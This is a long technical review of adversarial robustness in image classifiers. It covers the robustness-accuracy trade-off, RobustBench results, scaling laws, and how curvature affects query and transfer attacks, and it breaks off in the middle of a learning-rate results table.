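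Rounding takes little computation, so Nakkiran adds an example in which robustness takes a lot. Each input is a puzzle with its answer written faintly beside it. The ordinary classifier uses the faint answer and is 100% accurate. If an attacker erases that answer, the classifier has to solve the puzzle, which takes time exponential in the puzzle's length. Nakkiran concedes that a task this hard is unlikely to appear in nature, but the argument only requires a puzzle too hard for the networks in use.

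Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that the simplicity of the networks fully explains the trade-off, because deep networks are flexible enough to memorize even randomly labelled images. But memorizing a fixed set of images is easier than answering correctly everywhere around new ones, and the theorem about ReLU networks separates these two tasks. The objection therefore doesn't refute Nakkiran's idea, though nobody has shown that photographs resemble either example. If they resembled the puzzles, avoiding the trade-off would be possible in principle but would take more computation than any practical computer could perform.

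### Too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues investigated training set size as a cause of the accuracy loss. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had seen adversarial training help on small training sets and hurt on larger ones. These observations seem to conflict, but they could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved that with a weak attacker the gap first grows with more data and then disappears, while with a strong attacker it persists even with infinite data.

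Extra training examples can make a model less accurate even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan and colleagues explain why with a small linear problem. Suppose the true rule is to add features A and C and ignore B. The only training input has A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, so its label is 1. Many sets of weights fit this, and the training method picks the smallest: 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Now add an altered copy with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, whose correct label is still 1. The weights of A and B must now sum to 1, so the method sets both to 0.5. This brings A's weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves B's away from its true value of 0. If B has a variance of 10 in the population and A has a variance of 1, the mean squared error on unaltered inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would determine both weights and remove the error.

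Their remedy is robust self-training, which three groups, one including Raghunathan, had introduced in 2019 to improve robustness. An ordinary model first labels a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and a second model then trains robustly on that pool and the original data. This keeps the second model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. In the small example, where weight on B adds heavily to the error, the method splits the required total weight of 1 into 0.91 for A and 0.09 for B, and the error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never does worse than the ordinary model on unaltered inputs, and attacks do not increase its error.

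On CIFAR-10, self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy, so the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4. A fairer comparison gives ordinary training the same unlabelled images, which raises its clean accuracy to 96.4% and makes the gap 4.6 points.

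Defending against some attacks doesn't reduce accuracy in the first place. When the attacker could only rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about 10% of their size, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

The proof assumes that no permitted change to an input alters its true label, which rules out a conflict between robustness and accuracy in the population. It shows that a shortage of data can cause a loss of accuracy even without such a conflict, but it can't show that more data would recover the remaining 4.6 points.

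### A different definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the loss of accuracy comes from the training objective. Suppose a blurry image is a cat with probability 0.9, and a version a few colour values away is a cat with probability 0.7. A perfect model would output those probabilities. Mądry and colleagues' objective compares the output on the altered image with the probabilities for the original, so it penalizes the model for the correct 0.7. The true probabilities therefore don't minimize the objective, and training produces a model whose output changes too little between nearby inputs.

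Pang and colleagues propose a self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which compares each output with the true probabilities at the same point:

$$R_{\text{Mądry}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here p gives the true probabilities and p_θ gives the model's. x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A model that outputs the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero.

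Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so developers can't minimize SCORE directly. But if a proper distance replaces KL, SCORE and the usual robust error never differ by more than a constant C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the attack limit. Once the usual error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound on SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, then rose while the usual error kept falling.

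Pang and colleagues replace KL divergence with squared error. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.4%. On a larger network with a million generated images, they report 88.6% clean accuracy, against 86.0% for an earlier method with nearly equal robustness. Much of that gain seems to come from a lower weight on the robustness term, because their method reached only 86.6% clean accuracy with twice that weight. They concede that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

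Pang and colleagues keep the standard measure of robust accuracy when they test their models. They justify this by assuming that the most probable label never changes within the attack limit, even if its probability does. Under that assumption, no permitted attack can change the most accurate classifier's prediction, so accuracy and robustness can't conflict.

The assumption fails in the impossibility examples. On Zhang and colleagues' striped line, the stripe-following classifier would have a perfect SCORE because it always gives the label that belongs to the input's new position, yet an attacker can change all its answers. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the label describes. A malware author might alter a file until its measured features match those of harmless files. Most files with those features are harmless, so a filter that answers "harmless" is consistent with the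 true probabilities, but it lets the malware through.

### How far an accurate boundary has to move

Even where classes overlap, the cost of robustness may be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider two classes and place no restriction on the classifier. They compare the region A₀ that the most accurate classifier assigns to one class with the region A_ε assigned to it by the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes under an attack of size ε. Their Theorem 2.3 states that within any bounded part of the input space

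$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \;\le\; \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners} \\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.} \end{cases}$$

The Hausdorff distance d_H is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region. C does not depend on ε. The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere and that the lead of one class over the other grows at least in proportion to the distance from the accurate boundary.

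Corners matter because an attacker can change the label of any input within ε of the boundary, so a shorter boundary exposes fewer inputs. Cutting off a corner to a depth of r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which removes about εr in errors under attack. It also mislabels an area of about r², where one class is more likely by about r, and this adds about r³ in errors. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε.

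Dobriban and colleagues' unequal classes illustrate the smooth case. When the class centres are each a distance of 1 from the midpoint, the boundary moves by 0.69ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.69 for ε = 0.5 but 0.007 for ε = 0.01. The accuracy loss shrinks even faster, because inputs at the most accurate boundary are equally likely to belong to either class, so a small shift in the boundary barely lowers accuracy. At ε = 0.01, the loss is about 0.0004 of a percentage point.

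The theorem is much less reassuring for photographs. It limits how far the boundary moves, but a boundary in nearly the right place can still leave many inputs within the attacker's reach. The constant C also depends on the data and, for smooth boundaries, typically grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and 3,072 × 8/255 is about 96, while colour values run only from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the bound allows the boundary to be anywhere. Tsipras and colleagues' attacker also benefits from a large number of dimensions. Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it holds for every classifier.

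A second theorem extends the result to finite data, provided that both classes occur throughout the region. The number of samples required grows at least as fast as ε^(−3d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is roughly 10^6,900 images, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images. Morris and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the original proof of a lemma behind this theorem, and that they then wrote up the proof themselves. Both theorems describe the exact solution of the training problem, which no network is known to reach.

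### Overlapping or separated?

The dispute is over whether real tasks resemble the overlapping distributions of the impossibility proofs or the separated ones that Yang and colleagues assume. Distances between sampled images can't settle this, but human eyesight is better evidence. A cat photograph altered by 8/255 still looks like a cat, so no genuine dog photograph should lie within that distance of it. This argument is strong for pictures that people label confidently but weaker for ambiguous ones. It also doesn't rule out Tsipras and colleagues' suggestion that people have given up some accuracy for their robustness.

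The answer probably differs between tasks. Yang and colleagues describe standard image datasets as quite clean, with few dogs that look like cats, and warn that real applications are more complicated. A lender who predicts which borrowers will repay may see two identical applications with different outcomes. The distance between those classes is zero, so no positive r separates them, and even the best classifier must make some mistakes. Statisticians call its error rate the Bayes error, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that this error also caps provable robust accuracy. The attack limit matters too, since the separation guarantee on SVHN holds only up to about 12/255, not far above the usual 8/255.

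The two views imply different results as developers add data and enlarge their networks at a fixed attack limit. If the classes are separated, the loss in clean accuracy should keep shrinking towards zero, though perhaps too slowly to be useful in practice. If accuracy depends on features that the attacker can reverse, the loss should level off above zero.

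## How much accuracy robust image classifiers lose in practice

CIFAR-10 results go back far enough to check whether the accuracy loss shrinks over time. Since 2017, developers have trained larger networks on more images at the same perturbation limit of 8/255, and RobustBench tests them all with AutoAttack. Its list also includes one ordinary network, a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10.

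### Networks of the same size

The ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and none under attack. The table also includes robust networks of the same architecture, leaving out any that another listed network of that architecture beat on both measures in April 2026. The robust networks shown trained partly on synthetic images made by a generative model.

| WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
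|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | – |
| Robust, 10 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.69% | 63.89% | 1.1 points |
| Robust, 20 million synthetic images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 2.3 points |
| Robust, 20 million synthetic images (2024) | 92.16% | 67.73% | 2.6 points |

Raising robust accuracy to 64% lowered clean accuracy by about one point, but raising it another four points lowered clean accuracy by a further point and a half.

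These figures probably understate the loss, because no synthetic images are listed for the ordinary network. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, half a million extra images raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy by 1.2 points. If the ordinary network in the list gained as much, the last two losses would be about 3.5 and 3.8 points.

The highest robust accuracy on the list is 73.71%, for a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network's. But judging by its depth and width, it has roughly ten times as many parameters as the ordinary network, and the list has no ordinary network of that size.

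Two entries beat the ordinary network on both measures. Each combines the outputs of a ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16. One scores 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust, the other 95.19% and 69.71%. A robust WideResNet-70-16 alone scores 93.25% and 70.69%, so combining the networks seems to add about two points of clean accuracy and remove one to three points of robust accuracy. That is a good tradeoff for many uses, but it doesn't show that a classifier can be made robust without losing accuracy. The fair comparison is with two large ordinary networks combined, which would probably have even higher clean accuracy.

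The loss looks larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and a usual limit of only 4/255. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, holds a copy of RobustBench's ImageNet list and dates the last change to the underlying code to March 2025. The most robust entry is a Swin-L network with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. In 2021, Swin-L's developers at Microsoft reported 86.3% clean accuracy after ordinary training that started with a larger collection of photographs. Some of the difference of almost eight points may come from the training data. A mixture of two networks again has higher clean accuracy, at 81.48%, with 58.50% robust accuracy.

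### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained the WideResNet-94-16, also tried to predict how far robust accuracy can rise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they varied the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images, then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that relate these quantities to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They found that earlier record-holding models had used computation inefficiently, and they set the new record by balancing these quantities better. The scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

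This ceiling is an extrapolation to 16 points above the best network anyone had trained, and a different formula might fit the same measurements but level off elsewhere. A small experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues gave the ceiling some support. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of these images no longer looked like their original class.

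If that is right, a change of 8/255 sometimes alters the correct answer, contrary to the assumption behind the limit. A classifier that kept the old label on such an image would meet the benchmark's definition of robust even though people would judge the label wrong. The finding also weakens the argument from human eyesight that image classes are well separated, at least for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The finding doesn't explain most of the remaining failures, because the best network is still 16 points short of the predicted ceiling.

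In April 2026, no entry on RobustBench's list had a higher robust accuracy than this network's 73.71% when attacks other than AutoAttack are also counted. *MeanSparse* (2024) claimed 75.28% by adding an operation to the same trained network. The operation suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its average, on the theory that attacks depend on these variations more than ordinary accuracy does. But a gradient attack that replaces the operation with a smooth approximation cut robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's. The operation also slightly lowers clean accuracy, to 93.60%.

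On the other two datasets, accuracy also fell below that of the network without the operation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the claimed 44.78% fell to 42.25%, while RobustBench lists 42.66% for the network without the operation. On ImageNet, 62.12% fell to 58.92%, against 59.56% without it. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks partly to keep developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack, and in this case such an attack showed that the claimed accuracy was too high.

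### The law of robustness

The most robust networks are also among the largest. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. About n parameters are enough to fit n labelled points, as a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n points on a graph. But the fitted curve may swing steeply between them. If each point has d dimensions and the labels contain some random errors, fitting them smoothly takes on the order of nd parameters. "Smoothly" here means with a small Lipschitz constant L. For a model with p parameters,

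$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol ≳ leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the label noise. If p = n, the bound is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If p = nd, it falls to about 1. With 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million, while a WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters.

The proof works by counting functions. The theorem assumes that the data have isoperimetry, a property of spread-out distributions such as a Gaussian. In many dimensions, this property means that a gently sloping function gives almost the same output on nearly all points. The chance that one such function matches n random label errors is therefore tiny, roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the errors only if p is at least about nd/L², which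 rearranges to the bound above.

The law sets no limit on robust accuracy, because it concerns the model's steepest slope anywhere, while robust accuracy depends only on how the model behaves close to real images. It also applies only if the model fits its training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, so it doesn't cover a network that ignores mislabelled images. Having nd parameters doesn't guarantee smoothness either, since a network of any size can be steep.

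Nor does a smooth fit to the training images ensure robustness on new ones, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke left as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, work on it for models that predict a number and incur a squared loss. An attacker who moves an input a distance of ρ can change the output by at most Lρ. If the loss on unaltered training data is R̂, the loss on attacked training data is therefore at most (√R̂ + Lρ)². On new data, no predictor's expected loss can fall below the label noise σ², even without an attack. The gap between attacked test loss and attacked training loss is then at least

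$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

Suppose σ² = 0.25, R̂ = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1. The attacked training loss is at most 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.16. Making the model twice as smooth lowers Lρ to 0.05 and raises the guaranteed gap to about 0.19. If a model has memorized noisy labels, smoothness keeps its training loss low under attack but does not reduce its loss on new data. The inequality is useful only for overfitted models, and in this example the guaranteed gap falls to zero once Lρ reaches 0.3.

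For arbitrary data distributions, More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work without attacks. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that factor is only 1.004, so the bound barely constrains an image classifier. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it gives no reason to expect a larger network to be more robust. If the analysis covers only functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on the size of the attack.

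### Two methods that claim gains on both measures

If better training can remove the accuracy loss, it should raise clean and robust accuracy together. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) try to keep some of the fragile but useful features that adversarial training normally erases. Using another network that is already adversarially trained, they mark the pixel values that most affect its output, taking just enough to account for half of the total size of its gradient. During training, the attacker may change only the unmarked values, so the new network can still learn fragile features from the marked ones, though at test time the attacker may change any value.

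With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 74.39% to 82.34% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 28.40% to 35.10%. A larger WideResNet's clean accuracy rose from 83.85% to 86.07%, but its robust accuracy fell from 45.52% to 36.50%. It was more robust only at the smallest limit tested, 1/255, where robust accuracy rose from 80.07% to 81.26%.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that small limits matter more, because people can notice larger changes. They asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants recognized over 80% of images altered by up to 8/255 but missed almost all of those altered by 1/255. However, they knew some of the images were altered, and many classifiers run without anyone looking at the inputs.

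The bird photographs, which cover 200 species, also show how much the loss depends on the task. A 50-layer network's clean accuracy fell from 73.72% with ordinary training to 57.21% with the new method, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 1.64%. Replacing the automatic marks with human outlines of the birds changed these figures to 52.28% clean and 5.04% robust accuracy. An older method, which trains on the mildest alterations that still fool the network, did better than the version with human outlines on both measures, with 53.19% and 5.60%.

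In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images near the decision boundary, which an 18-layer network classified correctly but could misclassify after a change of only 0.8/255. Weakening the training attack on these images barely affected robust accuracy and could raise clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on the borderline images complicate the decision boundary and teach the network little that carries over to new images.

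Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on borderline images and adds a second training goal. For this goal, it attacks two variants of an image, such as two crops, and blends the results. The network's output on this blend should match its outputs on the two unattacked variants, blended in the same proportions. If the unattacked variants get "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, an equal blend of the attacked variants should get 0.8. Wang and colleagues show that, for small attacks, this goal penalizes curvature and higher-order changes in the network's output.

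The next table compares both methods with a 2022 entry from RobustBench. All the networks have 18 layers and were trained on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, and robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka, plain adversarial training | 74.39% | 28.40% |
| Redgrave and Czajka, new method | 82.34% | 35.10% |
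| Wang and colleagues, plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Wang and colleagues, basic version | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| Wang and colleagues, most robust version | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| RobustBench entry from 2022 | 85.71% | 52.48% |

Redgrave and Czajka's method doesn't improve on the best known trade-off between accuracy and robustness at 8/255. Its gain is large because it is measured against a weak baseline, and Wang and colleagues' plain adversarial training beats it on both clean and robust accuracy. Redgrave and Czajka's larger network reaches 86.07% clean accuracy and 36.50% robust accuracy, both lower than the 87.14% and 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method on a 34-layer WideResNet. The method may still help at 1/255, for which RobustBench has no list.

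Wang and colleagues start from a stronger baseline, but their gains are smaller. The basic version improves on plain adversarial training by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. It beats the best earlier method they reran by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results vary between runs. The most robust version, which builds on another group's method, improves on that method by 0.7 and 0.9 points but is worse than the 2022 entry on both measures. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 56.92% clean and 28.08% robust accuracy, while Ecosyste.ms gives 65.45% and 27.67% for the same 2022 method. Its robust accuracy there is 0.4 points higher and its clean accuracy 8.5 points lower, which does extend the frontier for networks of this size trained without synthetic images. An 18-layer network trained with synthetic images beats it on both measures, with 61.50% and 28.88%.

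### What data, size and method have removed

Pairs of entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list that differ mainly in one respect give a rough idea of what has reduced the loss.

| Main difference | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2017 to 2022 (WideResNet-34-10, no added images) | 87.14% → 88.71% | 44.04% → 57.81% |
| 20 million synthetic images (same method, slightly smaller network) | 85.31% → 92.16% | 57.09% → 67.73% |
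| From 18 layers to a WideResNet-70-16 (100 million synthetic images in both) | 87.35% → 88.74% | 58.50% → 66.10% |
| From a WideResNet-82-8 to a WideResNet-94-16 (300 million synthetic images in both) | 93.11% → 93.68% | 71.59% → 73.71% |

Better methods and larger networks mostly raised robust accuracy, while extra training images gave the largest gains in clean accuracy. The quality of the images matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million synthetic images in 2021 reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy, but one trained on 20 million images from a better generator in 2023 reached 92.44% and 67.31%. The models in each pair may also differ in training settings that the list doesn't show, so the gains from methods, network size and images can't simply be added up.

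Mądry and colleagues' method lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy compared with the listed ordinary network. The most robust networks of the same size as that ordinary network now lose 2.3 to 2.6 points, or perhaps 3.5 to 3.8 if the ordinary network is also trained on extra images. Extra data and better methods have therefore removed between half and two thirds of the loss on CIFAR-10, while robust accuracy has risen from 44% to about 67%.

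Going from the 2023 network, trained with 20 million synthetic images, to the current leader took 15 times as many images and roughly ten times as many parameters. Clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 6.4 points. These gains are consistent with an accuracy loss that slowly approaches zero, but also with one that levels off at a point or two.

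## The claim that smoothness helps against queries and hurts against transfer

The most robust CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images under constant attack. Zimmer and Karame look for protection that takes much less computation, in the settings every developer has to choose before training starts. They argue that the most important of these, the learning rate, controls how smooth a network's loss is, and that a smoother network resists query attacks better but transfer attacks worse. If they are right, a developer who expects only one of these kinds of attack could make a network more robust to it with almost no extra computation.

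### From the learning rate to smoothness

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step moves every parameter downhill by the slope of the loss for that parameter times the learning rate, η. Near a minimum, the loss for one parameter is roughly the parabola ½hθ², where h is the curvature and θ is the distance from the minimum. The slope is hθ, so one step takes θ to (1 − ηh)θ.

With η = 0.1 and h = 5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With h = 30, each step multiplies the distance by −2, so the parameter overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side, then four times as far away on the next step. Training can settle only where h is below 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 for a learning rate of 0.0001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp minima, while a low one allows training to settle in them but doesn't force it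 to.

Batch size, weight decay and momentum should have similar effects. Batch size is the number of images used to estimate each slope. Earlier work cited by Zimmer and Karame found that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size leads to flatter minima, so a larger batch should act like a lower learning rate. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, and momentum carries part of the previous step into the next. Zimmer and Karame treat lower values of both as weaker regularization, which should make the network less smooth.

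All this concerns curvature with respect to the network's parameters, whereas an attacker changes pixels. The two are related because the first layer multiplies pixel values by weights, so a small change in the image affects later layers much as some small change in those weights would. If the loss barely reacts to one, it should barely react to the other. Zimmer and Karame express this as a proportionality,

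$$\sigma(\nabla_\theta^2 L) \;\sim\; \sigma(\nabla_x^2 L),$$

where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, taken over the parameters θ on the left and over the pixel values x on the right. They assemble this from several earlier results and don't prove it. As a check, they measured the right-hand side on 100 CIFAR-10 images for networks trained at different learning rates, and it did rise as the learning rate fell.

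Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found a much weaker link between flatness over the parameters and smoothness over the pixels. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of TRADES.) They compared training methods that flatten the loss over the parameters with methods that penalize its slope over the pixels. The first kind also made networks smoother over the pixels, but they call this effect "marginal and unstable". The learning rate may therefore change smoothness, as Zimmer and Karame measured, even if flat minima are not a dependable way to get it.

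### How far a query attacker has to move

For the query half of their claim, Zimmer and Karame rely on Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, who worked out how far an attacker has to move an image to change its label. Suppose there are two classes, and the answer switches when the loss reaches a threshold t. The margin c = t − ℓ(x) is how much the attacker has to add to the loss. Close to the image, a quadratic approximates the loss after a change r:

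$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac12\, r^\top H r .$$

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian over the pixel values. If the change has length α, the gradient term adds at most ‖g‖α, which happens when the attacker moves straight uphill. The curvature term adds at most ½να², where ν is the largest eigenvalue of H, the same quantity that Zimmer and Karame call σ. The attack can therefore succeed only if

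$$\|g\|\,\alpha + \tfrac12\,\nu\,\alpha^2 \;\ge\; c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

If the gradient has length 1 and the margin is 1, an attacker has to move a distance of at least 1 when the loss is linear. With a curvature of 1 this minimum distance falls to 0.73, and with a curvature of 4 it falls to 0.50, because the loss gets steeper as the attacker moves.

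This is a lower bound, and the true minimum could be larger if the direction of steepest ascent differs from the direction of highest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add an upper bound by considering an attacker who moves only in the direction of highest curvature. It uses the same formula, with the gradient's component in that direction replacing ‖g‖. If that component is 0.5, the smallest successful change lies between 0.73 and 1.00 for a curvature of 1, and between 0.50 and 0.59 for a curvature of 4. The ranges don't overlap, so the smoother model is harder to fool in this example. The component averaged 0.43 of the gradient's length in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 in one fine-tuned on adversarial examples.

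Zimmer and Karame quote a simplified lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³. In this example it is −1 for a curvature of 1 and −7 for a curvature of 4. Since a distance can't be negative, the simplified bound gives no information here, and they need the exact bound for their argument.

Even the exact bound favours the smoother model only if the gradient stays the same. Doubling the gradient to 2 at a curvature of 1 lowers the minimum distance to 0.45, a bigger drop than quadrupling the curvature produced. A change in training that halves the curvature but increases the gradient could therefore make a network easier to fool.

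The bound also matters to every attacker, not only those who use queries, because it gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A query attacker has the further problem of finding that example in a limited number of attempts, and Zimmer and Karame suggest that this search converges more easily on a less smooth model.

Results from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that smoothness can also help query attackers. They tested an ordinary ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, against attacks limited to 4/255. A one-step attack left 38.0% of images correctly classified, and a twenty-step attack left 0.2%. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The smoother network was far more robust, but one step was now nearly as effective as twenty, because a slope measured once stays accurate over a longer distance.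 A query attacker who estimates slopes would benefit from this too. Smoothness therefore leaves fewer images open to attack but makes the remaining ones easier to exploit, so it helps against queries only if the first effect outweighs the second.

### Penalizing curvature directly

Adversarial training lowers curvature, but that might be a side effect of whatever actually makes the network robust. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ordinary trained networks and fine-tuned them for 20 more passes through the data with a penalty on curvature,

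$$\big\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The penalty measures how much the gradient changes between an image and a point a short distance h away, in a direction z given by the signs of the gradient. If the loss were linear, the gradient wouldn't change and the penalty would be zero. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't train the network to classify attacked images correctly.

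The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under a twenty-step white-box attack.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
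| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty alone therefore accounts for most of the robustness of adversarial training. Smoothing the model this way also lowers clean accuracy by 11.5 to 13.7 points. The robustness figures predate AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Increasing the attack on the larger network to 100 steps lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, as a query attacker would, left it at 44.5%. They didn't run a transfer attack, but this last result is the closest they come to directly testing Zimmer and Karame's claim that smoothness helps against queries, and it agrees with that claim.

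### Why smoothness might help a transfer attacker

Zimmer and Karame count a transfer attack as successful if the surrogate and the target both classify the original image correctly and the altered image fools both. In Proposition 1, they claim that an upper bound on the probability of success falls as the target's curvature rises. That probability needn't fall when its upper bound does, and it is doubtful whether the formula they derive supports the proposition.

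The intuition behind the proposition is about gradient similarity. If the target's loss is close to a straight slope and the attacker moves an image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, then, as Demontis and colleagues showed, the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would gain the full ε‖g_target‖. If the cosine is 0.25, the transfer attacker gets a quarter of that, and if it is 0, nothing.

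Zimmer and Karame measured this cosine on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached 0 as the target's learning rate fell. This is good evidence that a low learning rate makes a target's gradients less useful to an attacker with an ordinary surrogate.

It is weaker evidence that smoothness is the reason. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports that adversarial training made networks smoother but made their gradients less similar to those of other networks, so the two properties don't always increase together. The paper also reports that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks flat minima, produced gradients well aligned with those of networks trained in many other ways. At 8/255, attacks prepared on surrogates trained with this method succeeded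 against an ordinary ResNet-50 97.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for ordinary surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues changed the surrogate and kept the target ordinary, whereas Zimmer and Karame did the reverse. But the cosine between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network is the target. A flat minimum might therefore make a target easier to attack by aligning its gradients with those of other networks, even if smoothness over the pixels contributes little.

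The target's own slope, the other factor in the formula, further complicates the claim. Zimmer and Karame cite Demontis and colleagues to support the transfer half, but Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularized classifiers tend to have smaller gradients and to be more robust. When they increased the weight decay of a small network that distinguishes handwritten eights from nines, its gradients shrank and it made fewer errors under attack. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different types of model, but within one type, their results suggest that more regularized targets are more robust. A smooth target's gradients could therefore point in a direction that helps the attacker but be too small for the attack to do much damage.

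### What happened when the learning rate changed

In the main experiment, Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 15 learning rates, keeping the other settings at their defaults. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images within the usual 8/255 limit and averaged each result over three runs. The transfer attacker prepared images on ten surrogate models with various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attacker used up to 500 queries per image with SquareAttack, a score-based attack that tries random square-shaped changes.

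The table shows eight of the 15 learning rates for a single network. The default is 0.1.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.0004 | 85% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
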